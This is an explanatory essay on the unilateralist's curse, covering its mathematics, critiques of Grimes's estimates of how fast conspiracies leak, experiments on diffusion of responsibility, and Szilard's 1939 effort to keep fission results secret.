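# The unilateralist's curse and the single dissenting insider

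## How one insider's judgment can decide for a whole group

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a well-meaning group to act too often when any one member can act alone. The member with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone, because one person is enough to bring it about. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the pattern and modelled it mathematically in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their examples include cooling the climate and spreading altered genes through wild mosquitoes. Secrets fit the pattern unusually well, because one person can end a secret by telling it, and nobody can call the information back.

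"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" opens with a hypothetical example. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help other researchers prepare defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

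These scientists are in a unilateralist situation, where each member of a group can carry out, or block, an action whatever the others think. The man at the conference is a dissenting insider, a person with authorised access to a secret who judges that releasing it would do more good than harm. The scientist who most disapproves of the secrecy, and therefore takes the most favourable view of release, decides for the whole group. However strongly his colleagues disapprove of release, they cannot undo his remark by staying silent.

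Bostrom and colleagues also give a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, judging that the benefit of countering this secrecy outweighed the harm of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa towards the bomb. Nobody had entrusted the magazine with the secret, so more people may be able to release a secret than officially hold it.

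### The arithmetic

The disclosure value, V*, is the true net value to the common good of releasing the secret. It is positive if release would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Suppose N insiders hold the secret and none knows V* for certain. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and discloses if the estimate is above zero.

Now let V* be negative, so that the right course is silence. An insider goes wrong only if the error is positive and larger than the harm, that is, larger than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error falls below x. The chance that one particular insider wrongly favours release is then

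p = 1 − F(−V*).

The secret survives only if every insider avoids that mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one insider discloses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In a numerical example, Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If V* = −1, a lone insider wrongly releases the secret 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one insider releases it rises to 29% with two insiders, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four insiders. It is actually 49.9%, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

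| Insiders | Chance of release, V* = −1 | Chance of release, V* = −3 | Chance of release, V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 1.3% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 12.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 74.1% | nearly 100% |

A far more harmful release, with V* = −3, becomes likely by honest mistake only in a much larger group. About one insider in 740 misjudges it badly enough to disclose, so a group of ten will almost never release it. The chance of release rises to about 13% with a hundred insiders and 74% with a thousand.

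How reassuring this is depends on the units. With a standard deviation of 1, V* measures harm in multiples of the insiders' typical error of judgment, so the harm from a release at −3 is three times the size of that error. If the same insiders understood the matter less well and their errors were three times as widely spread, the release would behave like one at −1, and the chance that at least one of ten people would release it would rise from 1.3% to 82%. Disagreement among the insiders therefore matters as much as the size of the harm.

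This is one reason Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, lists rare catastrophes among the cases where the curse is most severe. His example is research that altered influenza viruses in ways that would be disastrous if the viruses escaped or terrorists copied the methods. There is little data on such disasters, so people have to rely on theoretical models, and their models lead them to very different views. Even a large harm does little to limit the curse if nobody can estimate its size to within a factor of several.

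Adding people to the group raises the chance of a wrongful release, which approaches certainty as the group grows. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove this in an endnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the published article, and give one exception. If there is a limit to how wrong an insider can be, and only an error beyond that limit would lead to a harmful release, the group can grow without danger. Errors that follow a bell curve have no such limit, but it is not known whether people's actual errors do.

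### Auctions and juries

Economists had long known the same problem as the winner's curse. For example, several oil companies bid for the right to drill in an offshore field. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, say $10 million, but each has only its own geologists' estimate, and the estimates run from $5 million to $20 million. The company with the highest estimate bids the most and wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest one is too high, and the winner has probably overpaid.

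The overestimate grows with the number of bidders. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, the highest of ten 1.54, and the highest of a hundred 2.5. An insider who discloses is in the winning bidder's position, because the silence of everyone else with the same secret is evidence that this insider's estimate is the outlier. A shrewd bidder allows for this by bidding less, and an insider could likewise require a higher estimate before acting alone. Unlike a bidder, who wants a profit and bears the loss from a mistake, the insider in the model wants the common good, and the loss falls on everybody.

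Laboratory evidence suggests that people often don't make this allowance without prompting. In a 1994 experiment by the economists Holt and Sherman, buyers made offers to a seller who knew what the item was worth, so the seller's acceptance was itself a reason to value the item less. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), which restates the results and offers a theory of the mistake, gives the average bid as 3.78, where fully rational buyers would have bid about 3.00.

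When Holt and Sherman changed the set-up so that the same neglect would make buyers bid too little, they did, averaging 0.74 when the best bid was about 1.00. Where the inference made no difference, the average bid was 2.03, against a prediction of about 2.00. The buyers could evidently handle the rest of the problem, but they failed to consider what it would mean if their offer turned out to be the one that counted. The experiment did not have many bidders competing with each other, so it is evidence about how people reason but does not show how fast the danger grows with the number of people involved.

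A more optimistic tradition holds that large groups judge better than small ones. Its oldest mathematical result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

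The insiders in the model meet these conditions. At V* = −1, each of them is right 84.1% of the time. If three of them vote on whether to release the secret, the majority is wrong 6.8% of the time; with five voters, it is wrong 3.1% of the time. If the same five people act separately on the same opinions, the secret comes out 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, though they describe the theorem as one about average estimates. Strictly, that is a separate result, which requires people's estimates to be right on average. Voting and averaging both let errors in opposite directions cancel, but in a unilateralist situation, the person with the largest error in one direction decides the outcome.

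### Good motives do not help

All the insiders in this model want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. None of them wants money, fame or revenge. Self-interest can also produce bad disclosures, and Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways in their working paper. What benefits the discloser may harm the public, or the discloser may misjudge even the private benefit. Both risks add to the curse. An employer who screened out every spy and everyone with a grudge would still face the percentages in the table, because they apply to the people who would pass the screening.

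A group of insiders can lean towards disclosure even if none of its members does. Each person is as likely to underestimate the value of releasing the information as to overestimate it, but an underestimate leads to silence, which changes nothing, while a large enough overestimate leads to a leak.

If insiders instead lean towards caution, underrating the value of release by 1 on average, a group of five discloses about 11% of the time at V* = −1, rather than 58%. This protection weakens as the group grows, and with 31 insiders release is again more likely than not. The working paper accepts that, for groups of intermediate size, the curse may usefully offset excess caution, but suggests that this is probably rare. That conclusion seems too hasty for secrets, because organisations that keep them choose people for discretion and train them in it, so a lean towards silence may well be normal.

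### What the model assumes

The results assume that the insiders share an aim, that their errors are independent, that each is free to act, and that the discloser loses nothing by disclosing. All four assumptions are simplifications, and each is inaccurate in a different way.

Whether a disclosure counts as an error depends most on the assumption that insiders share the same aims. If one insider cares above all about national security and another about public accountability, they may agree on every fact and still disagree about release. The formula can still describe how often somebody discloses, but it no longer follows that the discloser has made a mistake, because there may be no single V*. Jury theorems have the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they require a fact that makes one option correct whatever procedure the group uses, and that critics doubt whether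 such facts exist for political and moral choices. The curse applies most clearly where insiders disagree about consequences, such as whether anyone could really build the weapon.

The simple formula overstates the risk that a harmful secret gets out when insiders share evidence or training, because they then tend to err together rather than independently. It also overstates the risk when leakers could lose their jobs or go to prison, because it assumes that disclosure has no consequences for them.

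Freedom to act means that an insider can release the secret without anyone's help or permission, that one release is enough, and that no later check will catch a mistake. Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but thinks that society often has such checks. He gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. He says that the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because it will go through years of testing designed to find side effects. This holds even though many competitors are running similar searches, which would otherwise be a reason for caution. Markets similarly encourage many ventures that most people rightly expect to fail.

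This is a good objection to applying the curse everywhere, but it has less force for secrets. A later trial can rule out a bad molecule, but no later check can contain the details of the airborne virus once they have been shared at a conference. Going to a newspaper instead of publishing directly does add something like a later check, since editors may hold back the most dangerous parts. But editors compete, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the material will be published if even one outlet thinks the public interest outweighs the risk. Giving it to more journalists therefore increases the number of people who can release it.

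### When the secret ought to come out

So far V* has been negative. When a secret hides a crime or danger, V* is positive and silence is the mistake. Having more insiders then helps the public, because the secret stays hidden only if every insider wrongly keeps quiet. At V* = +1, this happens 15.9% of the time with one insider, 2.5% with two, and about once in 10,000 times with five.

Bostrom and colleagues treat this half of the model briefly, writing that positive initiatives pose no problem because somebody will very likely undertake them. That is true, but it doesn't settle how the gains compare with the losses, which depends on how many secrets deserve to come out.

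Suppose secrets come in two kinds, V* = +1 and V* = −1, in equal numbers. One insider acting on honest judgment produces an average gain of 0.34 per secret. Two insiders acting separately produce the same 0.34, because the extra good releases exactly balance the extra bad ones. With five the average falls to 0.21, and with ten to 0.09, so in this mixture the curse does make a large group do worse than a small one. Yet even ten uncoordinated insiders do better than keeping every secret, which would produce a gain of zero.

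The result depends on what share of the secrets deserve release. If only a quarter do, one insider still produces a small gain of 0.09, but five produce a loss of 0.18, which is worse than the lock's result. If three quarters do, five insiders produce a gain of 0.61, slightly more than the 0.59 from one. These numbers are only illustrative, since real secrets don't fall into two uniform types. But the model helps explain why some people fear lone disclosers and others admire them. Both groups can accept the model and still disagree about what share of secrets is wrongful.

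Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that history would have gone better if everyone had shown the restraint they propose, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that admission as a main piece of evidence for the opposite view. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, which is plausible, but they offer no count of either. Their clearest example of a lone decision that turned out badly does not involve secrets. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants devastated large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues say only that it is perhaps too soon to judge the case of the magazine and the hydrogen bomb.

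### When any one member can block

The curse also works in reverse. When an action needs everyone's cooperation, any one member can stop it, so the *least* favourable estimate determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

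The United Nations Security Council is a modern example, since each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interest, but governments often defend them as serving the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would hinder peace talks. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) presents a bargaining model with the same structure. The sponsor of a project needs every party to agree, and the problem reduces to persuading the one who is hardest to please.

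If five reviewers each hold a veto over a disclosure that would do good (V* = +1), and each is right 84.1% of the time, the group still blocks the disclosure 58% of the time. This is the original case with the signs switched. An organisation that requires unanimous consent for any release because it fears leaks will therefore release very few harmful secrets, but it will also withhold many that the public ought to know.

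Secrecy can be seen as a joint project of this kind, because it succeeds only as long as every insider cooperates. The mathematics is the same whether one describes the scientist at the conference as launching a disclosure or as vetoing a secret, though the description may affect how people feel about him.

### Three kinds of remedy

Each kind of remedy changes a different part of the formula. A deference norm is a rule or habit of letting others' judgment decide whether to disclose, whatever the insider believes. It lowers the chance that any one person acts on a mistaken estimate. The best-known example is Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, under which people become less ready to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. An access limit reduces N, the number of people who can release a secret alone, for instance by dividing the secret into parts or requiring two people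 to open the file together. A consensus procedure, such as a vote or a review committee, lets the group decide together, so that the outcome no longer follows the most extreme opinion in it. The entry on the curse at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, recommends group decisions, deliberation and deference, and includes leaks about weapons technologies among its leading examples. These remedies can conflict when applied to secrets, because a committee has to learn a secret before judging it, and each added member is another person who could leak it.

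## Does a secret leak faster when more people know it? Estimates from three exposed programmes

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a secret gets harder to keep with every person who learns it. The model's numbers are only illustrations, and few people have tried to measure how fast real secrets leak. The best-known attempt comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing could not last, because one of its many participants would expose it. He estimated how often people who share a secret reveal it, using three American programmes that insiders had exposed.

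The first of the three programmes was PRISM, the National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin from them after doctors had shown that it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the service, exposed the study in 1972. The third was a scandal at the FBI's forensic laboratory. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, revealed in 1998 that many of its tests were unsound, and a later official report found that at least 26 of its 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

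### Grimes's formula

Let p be the chance that one person reveals the secret in a given year, and N the number of people who know it. As in the model of the curse, the chance that at least one person reveals it that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes takes this as the average number of leaks per year. He assumes that leaks arrive at random at a steady rate and that one leak is enough to end the secret. If N stays constant, the probability that the secret is out after t years is

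L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)),

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The table gives Grimes's figures, and the last column follows from them.

| Programme | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per person per year | Chance of a leak in any one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 12% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 3% |
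| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in ten thousand | 12% |

For PRISM, 30,000 people with a p of 0.00000409 have a 0.1155 chance of a leak in a year. Multiplying by six years gives 0.693, so the chance of a leak within that time is 1 − exp(−0.693) = 0.50. The same steps give 25 × 0.0277 = 0.69 for Tuskegee and 6 × 0.1153 = 0.69 for the FBI, so by this estimate each secret had about an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

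That result was certain in advance. Each exposure happened only once, so Grimes could not observe how likely it was. He assumed that the probability had reached at least one half by the date of exposure and solved the formula for the smallest p that allows this. The even chances therefore come from his method and are not evidence for the formula.

The choice of one half also matters a good deal. We can't tell from a single leak whether a secret that came out after six years was well kept but unlucky, or badly kept and had already lasted longer than expected. If PRISM's chance of exposure within six years was really 5%, p was about 0.29 in a million, but if it was 95%, p was about 23 in a million, or 80 times as high.

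The three cases also show no sign that secrets leak faster when more people know them. The secrets of the FBI laboratory and the NSA, which was 60 times its size, both took six years to leak. The Public Health Service falls between them in size, and its secret took 25. Under the formula, leaks rise with N by assumption, so the equal times imply that each FBI employee was 60 times as likely to talk as each NSA employee. That could be true, but nothing in the data supports it over the simpler reading that head count made little difference.

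A gap that wide in p leaves the formula with very little predictive power. Grimes claims in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but this depends on treating a 5% risk of exposure as the most a conspiracy can tolerate. At his lowest p, 1,000 people have only a 4% chance of exposure within ten years, and the chance takes 170 years to reach one half. At the FBI rate, it reaches one half in about three years.

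### Counting the people who knew

The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that the number of people who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p rises a hundredfold, to about 409 in a million. Grimes says he deliberately chose large head counts because they make p small, which favours the conspiracy theories he is testing.

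This is a reasonable way to argue against a moon hoax, but only if the head count for the hoax is also limited to people who would have known the secret. Grimes uses NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 and finds a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people would have been in a position to reveal such a hoax. With 300 people and Grimes's p, a 95% chance of exposure would take about 2,400 years to reach. If only 300 people knew about PRISM too, p would be a hundred times higher and it would take 26 years. The two overcounts would roughly cancel if the same share of staff knew the secret in both organisations, but nobody knows whether that is so.

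The problem is clearest for small groups. At Grimes's lowest p, ten people could keep a secret for about 17,000 years before exposure became more likely than not. Robbins points to gossip as evidence that people are not this discreet. Grimes's p is an average over a whole workforce, most of whom had nothing to tell, so it is a very poor guide to how ten people who all know would behave. Ross, who is more sympathetic to Grimes's approach, accepts in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that it cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. People mostly apply the unilateralist's curse to secrets that start with small groups like these, including the airborne virus in Bostrom and colleagues' example.

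### Dating the leak

The durations are as uncertain as the head counts. Grimes counts Tuskegee from 1947, when in his view the study became unethical because penicillin was available. Hagen objects that the study deceived its subjects from its start in 1932. Counting from then gives 40 years instead of 25 and lowers p from 4.20 to about 2.6 in a million. For the FBI, Grimes counts from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. He mentions that counting from the laboratory's foundation in 1932 would make p more than ten times smaller.

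Hagen goes further and treats Tuskegee as a simple refutation of Grimes, arguing that if 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years, no calculation can show that groups of that size will fail to do so. But one such case is no surprise under Grimes's formula, which, with his lowest p, gives 6,700 people a 34% chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. Tuskegee is also a strange example of a secret, because the researchers published their findings in medical journals throughout, and the people they hid the truth from were the patients.

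The date when each of these secrets first leaked is also unclear. Hagen lists several people who spoke about NSA surveillance before Snowden. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described his employer's cooperation with the agency, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward, to little effect. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A separate group that included another health service employee sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. Grimes's dates mark the first leak that the public believed, although he assumes that one leak ends a secret.

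This difference is large for accusations of wrongdoing, because an accuser needs proof, but much smaller for technical secrets. Somebody who receives the design of a weapon can test whether it works without waiting for a newspaper to confirm it. Even if Grimes's rates were right for scandals, they could be far too low for the disclosures that the curse makes most worrying.

### Secrets that nobody has revealed

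Grimes chose three secrets that came out, and nobody can list the ones that didn't. Suppose that for every programme like PRISM, nine others of the same size kept their secrets for the same six years. There would then be one leak in 60 programme-years instead of one in six, and the true p would be about a tenth of the estimate. Grimes admits that his choice of cases may inflate his estimate of p. He thinks his generous head counts more than offset this, and adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate were exposed quickly. But Watergate is also a secret that came out, so using it as evidence introduces the same selection bias.

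The three cases are also alike in two ways that matter for the curse. First, all three exposures were deliberate. Grimes defines p to include accidents as well, but these cases don't show how often people lose documents or let something slip. Limiting access would reduce those accidental leaks too, whereas a norm of deference would not. Second, all three secrets concealed conduct that Grimes regards as scandalous. People in the curse model disclose more readily when disclosure looks more valuable, so a rate taken from scandals should not carry over to secrets that most insiders think worth keeping.

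Dentith argues in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that none of the three disclosers was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for example, took no part in the fraud he reported. Hagen replies that all three nevertheless worked inside the institutions concerned. For present purposes Hagen's reply is the better one, because a dissenting insider needs access to the secret but need not have helped create it.

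### The correction and the follow-up

The criticism that led to a formal correction was about a different part of the paper, where Grimes let the number of conspirators shrink as they died. In one of his graphs, the probability that a secret shared by 5,000 people has leaked climbs to 38% after 29 years and then falls. This is impossible, because a leaked secret can't become secret again. Three days after publication, a reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the fall to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that assumes a constant rate. In March he published a *Correction* (2016) that adds up the rate over time instead.

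The results for constant N, which include all three values of p, did not change. Other readers replied that this left only a textbook formula and three data points. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, answered that three estimates were better than none. But the estimates did not narrow the range of plausible answers by much, so this is not a good defence.

Even after the correction, Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, a probability that can never exceed 1, as the average number of leaks per year. The formula therefore never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know the secret, and a 95% chance of exposure always takes at least three years to reach. This limit has a negligible effect for groups the size of the NSA, but it determines the results for very large ones.

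*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the method to claims about the pandemic, counting in weeks instead of years. Grimes finds that a "grand conspiracy" of about three million people across health agencies, drug companies and telephone companies would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 14 weeks. Under the yearly version of the formula, the same conspiracy would take about three years. The weekly answer is more sensible, but changing the unit of time should not change the result elevenfold.

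The follow-up contains no new leaks and takes its p from the 2016 paper. Grimes does use it to answer critics of the head counts, who had argued that an organisation can compartmentalise a secret so that most people know only the part their work needs. He replies that this fails for scientific hoaxes, because outside researchers check each other's results and would discover the fraud. He has a point about the safety of a vaccine, which thousands of laboratories can study, but his argument doesn't help with a secret weapons programme, where outsiders never see the results.

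### When insiders make the same mistakes

Hagen accepts that, all else being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to come out. In practice, group size often changes other things too, including how much each new member adds to the range of opinion. The basic formula treats insiders' errors as independent, but people who share a secret usually attend the same briefings and read the same files.

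To represent this, we split each insider's error into a shared part z and a private part. If both parts vary equally, the errors of any two insiders have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means no connection and 1 means they always err alike). We keep the overall spread of errors the same as before, so each insider alone still wrongly favours a harmful release (V* = −1) 15.9% of the time. With both parts measured in their own standard deviations, everyone stays silent if every private part is below √2 − z. The chance of a release is therefore 1 minus the average of F(√2 − z)^N over all values of z, where F(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

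At a correlation of 0.5, the risk with ten insiders is 54%, compared with 82% when their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 30%. The risk still rises with the number of insiders, but much more slowly than when errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, ten insiders pose about the same risk as four or five independent ones, and a hundred pose about the same risk as eleven.

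Shared errors also make it more likely that a whole group will keep a secret it should reveal. If release would do good (V* = +1), ten independent insiders will all wrongly stay silent in about one in 100 million cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will do so in about one in 200. Tuskegee may be an example. Hagen observes that many of those involved, perhaps most, seem to have kept believing that the study was justified even after penicillin proved effective. The FBI's hair analysts, nearly all of whom gave misleading testimony, also seem to have shared a blind spot.

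The people who exposed these programmes stood somewhat apart from those running them. Buxtun learned of the study through his job but was not one of its researchers, and Snowden was a contractor. Three cases prove little, but this is what one would expect if shared training keeps a group united. Telling a secret to one more member of the same team probably adds less risk of a leak than telling somebody from another profession, but it also gives less protection against a mistake that the whole team is making.

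### When speaking is costly

Whitehurst lost his job and was not vindicated for ten years. The simplest way to add such a loss to the model is to assume that insiders disclose only if their estimate of the public benefit exceeds their personal loss. If that loss equals one unit of V*, each insider wrongly releases a secret with V* = −1 only 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten insiders does so falls from 82% to 21%, but personal loss alone does not reverse the curse, because with a hundred insiders the chance rises to 90%.

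A stronger effect appears when insiders expect someone else to make the sacrifice. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person must make a sacrifice for all to benefit, so each hopes another will. Suppose N insiders all agree that a secret should come out. Each gains b if anyone discloses it, but the discloser loses c, which is less than b. If nobody discloses it, they all get nothing.

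An insider who discloses is certain to end up with b − c. One who stays silent gets b unless everybody else stays silent too. If each of the others is silent with probability q, silence is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. Everyone can behave alike, and sometimes speak and sometimes not, only if the two choices are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

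The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). In this equilibrium, a larger group is *less* likely to reveal the secret.

| Insiders | Chance that each one discloses, c/b = 0.2 | Chance that anyone discloses, c/b = 0.2 | Chance that anyone discloses, c/b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 36% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 24% |
| 10 | 16% | 83% | 22% |
| 100 | 2% | 80% | 20% |

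Most of the fall in the chance of disclosure comes with the first few extra people. After that, how much an insider loses by speaking (c) matters far more than the number of insiders. In a group of ten, raising c from a fifth of b to four fifths cuts the chance of disclosure from 83% to 22%, while adding another 90 people lowers it by only two or three percentage points.

The game also has asymmetric equilibria, in which one particular person always speaks and the others rely on that, so the size of the group makes no difference. This seems plausible where one insider has the documents and the rest have only suspicions. The symmetric equilibrium fits better where the insiders are much alike and can't safely discuss who should go first, which fairly describes many people who share a secret.

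### Evidence from experiments

Psychologists call the tendency to leave a task to others diffusion of responsibility. In the best-known experiment on it, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students hold a discussion over an intercom. One speaker, actually a recording, appeared to have a seizure. Of the participants who thought nobody else was listening, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

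As the number of listeners grew, each became much less likely to act, but there were more people who could. If listeners had acted independently at the observed rates, the chance that at least one sought help would have been 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The two effects nearly cancel, so the experiment supports neither the steep rise in the basic model of the curse nor a clear fall. However, it involved a sudden emergency in which helping carried little risk and was clearly right.

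Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, studied a situation closer to that of insiders with a secret. In their game, one player divides a pot of money among several others, and only some of them, the insiders, know its size. The rest, the outsiders, can reject an offer that looks unfair, which costs the insiders money too. When the pot is small, a fair offer may look too low, so insiders gain by telling the outsiders the truth. They have nothing to gain by revealing that the pot is large, and would do so only out of concern for the outsiders.

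In the working-paper version, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, insiders with money at stake did not leave reporting to others, even though they could have earned still more by letting somebody else speak. When altruism was the only motive, the presence of other insiders made people much less willing to report. Grimm, Choo and colleagues concluded that whistleblowing policies should make sure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group. Participants could lose only some money, whereas real insiders can face prosecution, so the experiment is better evidence about motives than about how often real insiders speak.

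The result is a problem for the basic model, which assumes that insiders are pure altruists, the people who held back in the experiment when others could speak. People who expect to sell the story or win an official reward are less likely to wait, and for them the chance of a leak should rise with N much as the simple formula predicts.

What insiders stand to lose by speaking can also change while N stays the same. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members have little to lose and much to gain by revealing it, and points out that a change of government can suddenly make an old conspiracy defectible. Dentith's example of Snowden shows how hard this is to measure. Dentith writes that Snowden had a lot to lose, but that the rewards of disclosure turned out to be greater. The main evidence for this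 is that he disclosed, so the explanation is circular in the same way as Grimes's p.

An insider's beliefs about colleagues probably matter most. The scientist who mentions the airborne virus at a conference knows that the others oppose publication, so he has no reason to wait for one of them to do it. The curse operates in full in such a group. An insider has more reason to wait if he thinks many colleagues privately agree that the secret should come out, as they might about an obvious abuse. If so, diffusion of responsibility protects secrets least when most insiders rightly want to keep them, and most when nearly everyone inside believes they should come out.

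## Atomic research, 1939 to 1945: a voluntary silence, then restricted access

In the spring of 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a discovery secret through an agreement that no law or employer enforced. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which chemists in Berlin had discovered a few months earlier. Almost everyone he and his friends contacted agreed, but one laboratory in Paris refused, and the plan collapsed. This was a unilateralist situation, but the laboratories were also competing for credit, which the model leaves out.

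The dangerous fact was the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release energy. If each split also releases enough new neutrons, they can split other nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released any neutrons.

### Szilard's appeal

Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew which element might sustain one. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes Szilard's 1935 proposal to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Scientific secrecy was alien to the leading British physicists. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at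 the time.

Szilard tried again at Columbia University when he heard about fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls going with Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi and Szilard could have agreed on the odds and still disagreed about secrecy, because Fermi thought it prudent to play down an unlikely danger rather than prepare for it, as Szilard wanted to do.

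On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. He warned that he might cable in a few weeks to propose withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they reported in the 18 March issue of *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

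Two teams at Columbia had meanwhile found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. The other two outvoted him, and he arranged for the journal to delay publication. This is a clear example of a deference norm, because Fermi went along with the majority while still disagreeing with it.

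When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also expected the French to stop publishing too if Columbia stayed silent, because Columbia would see their results and they would not see Columbia's. The two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

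While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban, cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also working on fission. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted both that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that physicists could hide important results from the military, but he went along with the plan.

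Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work on neutrons. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless side effect, released some seconds after fission, and that the group had since promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their papers too. Joliot-Curie cabled that he preferred to publish now.

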